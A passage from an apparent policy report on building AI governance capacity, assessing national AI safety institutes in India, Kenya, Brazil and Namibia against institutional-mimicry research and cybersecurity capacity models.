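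**University partners** can add people more cheaply. In Indonesia's AI Talent Factory, the communications ministry gave students at Brawijaya University two policy problems, one of which was how to remove online gambling content. The students collected and cleaned their own data and retrained open models. According to GovInsider's *Indonesia aims to build AI sovereignty through the AI Talent Factory*, the resulting model was very accurate and the government adopted it immediately. This is better evidence than enrolment numbers, because the students produced something the state wanted. But they mainly learned to build AI rather than test it. The ministry could ask the next class to find faults in the first class's model, and then count how many graduates take public jobs.

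**Shared posts** are supported by arithmetic but little other evidence. If a central bank and a health ministry each need a statistician for half the week, one full-time job is more attractive to applicants than two part-time ones and costs no more. The arrangement may fail when both employers need the statistician in the same week, as could happen after an update to a model that banks and hospitals both use. The contract should state which employer has priority.

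**Diaspora schemes** aim to recover some of the skills lost to emigration. A Kenyan engineer in London could review a test plan for a few hours a month, or return for a year to train a team. Bitkom expects a sense of mission, fast decisions and excellent colleagues to attract top specialists more than pay does, and notes that Britain's prime minister personally helped to recruit the country's first ones. An institute in Nairobi couldn't match Britain's access to frontier models, but it could give Kenyans abroad a way to help at home. Many of the best-qualified emigrants will work for AI companies, so the institute would have to bar them from testing their employers' models.

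**AI tools** can reduce the staff's workload by writing much of the code for a test, drafting translations and sorting through logs. In the laboratory's sample budget, a well-checked automated judge cut the cost of annotation by 90%. These savings are easier to demonstrate than the benefits of a diaspora scheme. But the institute would still need speakers of each language and a statistician to check the automated judges. The tools might also help an institute keep its engineers by taking over the dullest parts of the job.

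### How to find out whether training lasts

Surveys of participants can provide some initial evidence if they ask about the work. *Findings and recommendations*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, covers a trial of a tool for assessing government AI projects. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said the draft tool had helped them identify risks that their existing processes would have missed. But most participants tried it only on simple, low-risk projects, and many assessments ended at the first stage, so the trial provides less evidence about how officials would handle a difficult case.

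A better study would ask officials to find a hidden fault in a system, such as loan software that treats applicants differently depending on their surname. When more people apply for a course than it can take, the organisers could choose participants by lottery and give the same exercise to those who missed out. If 40% of untrained officials and 70% of trained ones found the fault, a study would need about 40 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. The German-aided course for 23 policymakers was too small for this, but the Indonesian programme, with more than 250 officials, was large enough. A second exercise a year later, with a different fault, would show how much the trained officials remembered.

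Individual scores are not enough, because an office can lose its capacity when trained staff leave. A government should also record how many trainees are still in public service after two years, and whether their office can repeat a test without the original trainers. Brazil's CERT.br is an encouraging precedent because it teaches its foreign-designed courses itself. A donor could encourage similar independence by withholding its last payment until the office has tested an updated model by itself, with at least one staff member who never took the original course.

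## Whether new institutions do the work they were created for

Even well-trained testers achieve little in an institute that exists mainly on paper. Governments and donors have set up many courts, schools and budget systems that look right but do little, and researchers have studied how this happens. This research is a useful guide to new AI bodies, most of which are too young to judge by results alone.

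### Copying the form without the function

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere but not its function. In Solomon Islands, an international aid mission produced a modern courthouse and jail that each cost millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

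In India, a 1996 survey of several states found that 48% of rural teachers were absent. In 2001 the government launched a national programme that expanded school budgets, hiring and teacher training, and enrolment rose. When researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary absentee figure was again 48%.

Pritchett and colleagues accept some copying, since a vaccine works in any country. Copying fails when the work depends on many daily judgements by staff, as teaching and settling land disputes do. AI governance includes both kinds of work. A laboratory in Nairobi can use Britain's testing software almost unchanged, but a copied organisation chart will not help staff decide whether a bank is justified in refusing Marathi-speaking shopkeepers.

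The researchers call a state that hardly improves despite constant reform a "capability trap", and they estimated how long escape would take. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. It had therefore gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and at that pace would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. For the 15 weakest states, the average across three such measures was 672 years. These figures assume that past rates continue and are not forecasts, and a few countries that have barely improved raise the average. They are also of little use for judging India, which the paper treats as a state of moderate capability.

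### Why donors and governments reward the copy

An organisation can win support by solving problems or by resembling organisations that outsiders admire. Resemblance is quicker to achieve and easier to show. Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* explains that donors much prefer to measure their success by the inputs they provide and the reforms under way. For example, an aid project can build a courthouse before its term ends, but the court needs much longer to establish a record of fair trials.

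Governments also benefit from a new institute, which gives a minister something to announce at a summit, holds off critics for a while and may improve the country's place in an international ranking. Officials may be acting in good faith, believing that Britain's institute works because of its structure, when its staff and its access to models probably matter more.

Pritchett and colleagues also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving a young organisation work far beyond its capacity. When the organisation fails, people lose faith in the reform, and staff never get to learn from easier tasks. A law requiring a 12-person institute to check every high-risk AI system in the country would be an example.

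### Starting from a local problem

The same researchers proposed an alternative called problem-driven iterative adaptation. Officials start with a problem that people in the country already want solved. They try a small fix, check quickly whether it worked and adjust it. They build a larger organisation only around what succeeds. They need permission from their superiors to experiment, and support from the people who will have to use the result.

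India's central bank could work this way on complaints that lenders' AI turns away honest shopkeepers. Two officials might submit 200 pairs of loan applications to one bank's system, with the applications in each pair differing only in the language of their documents. If the bank blamed bad translations for a difference in results, the officials would correct the documents and try again. After testing three banks, the central bank would know which skills it lacked and could hire for them. By then, it might already have made a bank change its software without creating a new institution.

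The main criticism is that the method assumes a superior who wants the problem solved and will tolerate failed attempts. In a capability trap, leaders often gain from the appearance of reform and have little reason to allow such attempts, so the method can help only where a minister is already willing.

It may also be hard to expand. Pritchett and colleagues themselves criticize small local projects because they rarely change a whole system, and note that even the Grameen Bank, famous for lending to poor villagers, has not fundamentally changed finance in Bangladesh. A fix that works at three Indian banks could likewise leave the wider system unchanged.

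Learning by trial has a further limit for AI, because it needs frequent feedback and rare disasters do not provide it. For such disasters, a procedure that another country has already worked out is probably the better starting point.

### A ladder for judging a new body

Six rungs separate an announcement from useful work. Each needs its own evidence, because a government can easily mistake one for the next.

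| Rung | Evidence that counts | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister or ministry names the body and its task | An adviser's recommendation |
| Legally founded | A law, order or registration that settles who runs it and to whom it answers | A website |
| Funded | Money it has received and can spend | A planned allocation that the finance ministry may cut |
| Staffed | Named people whose main job is there | Organisations that have applied to be partners |
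| Publishing results | Findings with methods that others can check | Principles, plans and accounts of events |
| Changing a decision | A regulator, buyer or company that acts differently because of its work | Praise, or a seat at a meeting |

Only the top rung shows directly that an institution does its job. In the loan example, an institute would reach it if the Reserve Bank of India made a bank change its cut-off because of a test. A favourable result also counts if a hospital was waiting for it before buying a product.

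A body can reach the rungs out of order. India's CERT-In, for example, was already working five years before it was formally appointed the national response team. The ladder can also underrate a body whose best work is confidential, or one whose existence alone leads banks to check their software more carefully.

### India's institute

In December 2024, Derek O'Brien, a member of India's upper house, asked whether the planned AI safety institute would advise rather than regulate, and whether the government had decided how to select its members. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answered neither question directly. It described a consultation on the institute's scope and operating model, listed the government's AI programmes and cited a Stanford University ranking that put India among the top four countries.

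The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute in January 2025. According to *India Takes the Lead* (2025), an article from IndiaAI, the agency that runs the national AI mission, the institute "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model. The hub would start inside the mission, and universities, research bodies and companies would join it to carry out projects.

In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to apply as partners, and it later extended the deadline to 9 July. Each partner would create its own "cell", and the institute would assign technical work according to each cell's expertise. With this design, projects can continue for years with nobody at the institute to combine the results or take them to a regulator.

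Thirteen projects have received support. The mission had chosen the first eight by December 2024, before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so those eight are not evidence that the institute works. Tech Observer's *IndiaAI selects five AI projects for deepfake detection* lists the other five, which a committee picked from more than 400 proposals. Three detect deepfakes, one measures gender bias in language models for farming, and one, Anvil, looks for security weaknesses in generative AI. If the mission's entire safety allocation went to these 13 projects, each would receive about $185,000 over five years.

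On 7 October 2026, some 20 months after the announcement, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, told a conference in New Delhi that the 13 projects were in place, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). He said the mission intended to add more once the institute was formally constituted, which had not yet happened.

Mayank Vatsa of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, which is involved in two of the 13 projects, complained that India had not produced any AI safety benchmarks. That understates the work of the Indian researchers who adapted an American bias test to cover caste, and of Tattle, whose contributors wrote safety prompts in Hindi. But developing Indian benchmarks is part of the safety institute's official mandate, and neither effort depended on a formally established institute.

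The day after Shrivastava spoke, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). He said he would ask his department for a paper focused on safety (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026), which suggests that officials had not finished one and perhaps had not started. By 6 December the paper was four weeks late. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

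A short delay may be sensible after a period of surprising results, but models will keep advancing, so the same reason could justify postponing the paper indefinitely. Keeping a ministry up to date on new models is also part of a working institute's job.

Shrivastava's remark seems to contradict IndiaAI, which states on its website that the institute "has been established". The statements can both be true if "established" refers to a programme inside the mission, with a mandate and projects, and "formal constitution" refers to a body with its own legal basis and leadership. This is the most likely explanation, although neither source defines its terms. A foreign laboratory or AI company that wants to sign a confidentiality agreement may therefore have to deal with the mission rather than the institute.

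The mandate is also a clear case of premature load bearing, which means giving an organization tasks before it has the capacity to do them. IndiaAI makes the institute responsible for "protecting Indian citizens from any harm from the use of AI", but the institute's budget is far too small for that.

### Kenya's institute

Kenya has evidence for the fifth rung but little for the ones below it. Its staff wrote fraud tasks for a 2025 joint test and co-authored the published report. According to the August 2025 proposal for a continental institute, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, yet Adan and colleagues refer to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" taking part in the test. The most likely explanation is that a few people represent Kenya under that name without a separate organisation behind them.

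If so, Kenya has done the opposite of mimicry, because it does some of the work of an institution without much of the formal structure. The arrangement is cheap and has already produced useful work, but it could end if a couple of people resigned. Co-authorship does not show that Kenya could run such a test alone, and there is no documented case of a Kenyan regulator or ministry changing a decision because of the results.

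### Brazil's missing body

Brazil has set aside some money for AI safety but, according to published sources, has no institute dedicated to it. Its AI bill was still in Congress in November 2026.

Brazil's low place on the ladder understates its capacity. A rating limited to bodies with "AI" in their names would miss the electoral court, whose rules companies had to follow in the 2026 elections, and the cybersecurity response team CERT.br.

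### Namibia's institute

A Namibian government task force recommended a national AI institute in 2022. UNESCO then helped Namibia's research commission assess the country's readiness for AI, and the resulting 2025 report called for a national responsible AI institute, according to van der Walt in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*. The allAfrica commentary *Why Namibia's Ai Future Won't Be Found in a Report* objected that such calls had already been on the country's to-do list for three or four years. Early in 2026, about four years after the task force's recommendation, three officials from the commission still described the institute as "proposed" (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026, *Namibia*).

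The commission opened it on 23 September 2026 and structured it around four gaps that its own assessment had found, as Whitehead (2026), in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*, reports. Peters and colleagues list the assessment's main obstacles in four groups, which are probably the same four gaps:

- a lack of AI regulation and of well-prepared data
- limited expertise and training
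- gaps in infrastructure
- low public awareness

Starting from Namibia's own weaknesses is closer to the problem-driven approach than copying Britain's institute would be. But the institute can close only some of these gaps itself. It can train people and explain AI to the public, but it cannot pass the data protection and cybersecurity laws that Namibia lacked in early 2026, or connect the 693 of the country's 2,004 schools that had no internet in 2023. Efforts to build expertise had also begun without the institute. Namibia's central bank paid for an AI and robotics accelerator at a public university, which supports the country's first bachelor's degree devoted to AI.

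The task force wanted the institute to coordinate research, encourage adoption, help new ventures and recruit experts. It did not list testing models for safety, so the number of tests the institute publishes would be an unfair measure of its success. A better sign would be a ministry buying a more suitable crop-forecasting tool on the institute's advice. In early December the institute was ten weeks old, which is too soon to expect that.

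| Rung | India | Kenya | Brazil | Namibia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2025 | Listed in the international network by November 2024 | No dedicated institute on record | Opened September 2026 |
| Legally founded | Still to come in October 2026 | Not documented | AI bill still in Congress | Not documented separately from the commission, which dates from a 2004 law |
| Funded | 13 projects, through the AI mission | Not documented | Initial allocation of about $7 million, but no body to spend it | Not documented |
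| Staffed | Partner cells planned | At least the co-authors of the joint test | No body to staff | Not documented |
| Publishing results | No tests documented | Yes, with other countries | No | Too early |
| Changing a decision | Not documented | Not documented | Not by a new body | Too early |

"Not documented" is weaker than "no", because a small government team may do good work and publish nothing about its budget or staff.

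### What countries learned from cybersecurity

National cybersecurity bodies are much older than AI institutes, so they have a longer record to assess. The most widely used tool for assessing them is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM). Its developers and partners have applied it more than 120 times in over 85 countries, according to Albayaydh and Flechais.

The model covers five areas: policy and strategy, culture and society, education and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technology. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, and use their answers to place each part of the system at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic". This is a reasonable way to compare dozens of countries at moderate cost, but participants often run the institutions they describe and may not know how well those institutions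 serve everyone else.

Evidence that higher scores bring better protection is mostly indirect. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of 78 countries by Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González, which found that economic development and the scale of internet use, rather than regional culture, largely explained why regions scored differently on cyber culture and society. This complicates linking scores to outcomes. If high-scoring countries lose less money to fraud, they may also be richer, with newer computers and better banks, so a simple comparison would give their institutions too much credit. Case studies from Uganda, which Albayaydh and Flechais also cite, suggest that progress at national level has run ahead of implementation on the ground.

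Albayaydh and Flechais argue that the model misses households. They describe a domestic worker in an Amman home who does not know that the living room camera streams to a phone she has never seen. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but she could not name an authority that would hear her complaint. Her situation would not lower Jordan's score. A government can also get credit for a public awareness campaign that few people saw or understood.

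They find four reasons why national institutions fail to reach people at home:

- People do not understand the rules or the devices.
- Whoever controls a device has power over the others in the household.
- There is no complaints procedure that ordinary people can use.
- Some people lack an affordable connection.

A study from China, based on interviews with 26 migrant domestic workers and five agency staff, concluded that data protection law had reinforced employers' power because the workers could not use it in practice.

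The criticism is persuasive, but its evidence is uneven. The paper combines fieldwork in Jordan with other researchers' studies and collects no new data. It also concedes that a national assessment cannot be expected to examine every home. It proposes a modest change, adding four low-cost indicators to existing assessments. A central bank could do something similar for AI by asking 200 refused loan applicants whether they knew how to get a human to review the decision. If only ten did, the appeals desk would be of little use to most applicants, even if the regulations described it well.

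### What AI readiness measures count

UNESCO's AI readiness assessment of Namibia covered legal, technical, social, educational and economic conditions, according to TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Such an assessment gives a government a fairly detailed list of what is missing, such as trained staff or a data protection law. But it only covers readiness, and a country can be ready to govern AI for years without doing so.

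The AGILE Index, which is specific to AI governance, extends the CMM's approach by scoring a state's institutions. Albayaydh and Flechais object that such indices treat the score as a substitute for the protection people receive. A safety institute that has never tested anything could raise a country's score if the scorers checked only whether it existed.

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, gives each country a single score. Namibia scored 33.28, according to the Namibian newspaper Informanté. Sub-Saharan Africa scores well below every other region. The OECD attributes part of that gap to weak infrastructure and data governance rather than to a lack of AI strategies. Governments need both infrastructure and data governance to carry out a strategy, so publishing another one would do little for a country in Namibia's position.

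These rankings also disagree. One comparison of seven leading AI readiness indices found average correlations of only 33% to 47%. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, scores on one index account for only about 11% to 22% of the variation in another. Some disagreement is natural because the indices measure different things, but donors who relied on different indices could easily fund different sets of countries.

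Averages also hide differences within a country. India places high in the Stanford ranking because it has real strengths in AI, and the ministry could truthfully cite the ranking in parliament. But O'Brien still did not learn from it what the institute would do or who would run it.

### What separates working bodies from nominal ones

CERT.br and CERT-In are the clearest successes among the bodies in emerging economies described so far. Outsiders regularly bring them problems and would notice if nobody answered. Both have permanent staff and regular funding, though CERT-In needs more of each. They also pass their findings to someone who can act on them, such as a bank or a network owner. India's AI institute still lacks a comparable regular task, since a research grant can end without a bank or ministry needing the result.

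Legal status separates these institutions less clearly. CERT.br still has no power to compel anyone. Legal authority becomes important when others refuse to cooperate, and CERT-In's six-hour reporting requirement rests on an act of parliament. India's delay in formally establishing its AI institute would therefore matter less if the institute were already testing systems for a regulator.

This finding is only moderately firm. It rests on a handful of bodies with good public records, and response teams that failed probably left fewer records. The AI bodies are also much younger than the response teams. India and Brazil already had many network specialists, which may explain both the design of their response teams and their success. Response teams also receive a steady stream of reports, whereas a body that watches for rare dangers may look idle until it is needed.

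Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply by sending the same harmless, clearly labelled incident report to the national response team in each of the 85 or so countries with a CMM assessment. The teams would consent beforehand but would not know the date. Researchers would record how long each team took to give a useful answer and compare the times with the country's maturity score, the team's budget and its legal powers. For AI institutes, they could send an open-weight model with a known fault. An institute would show that it works, whatever its legal form, if it found the fault and got the right regulator to act on it.
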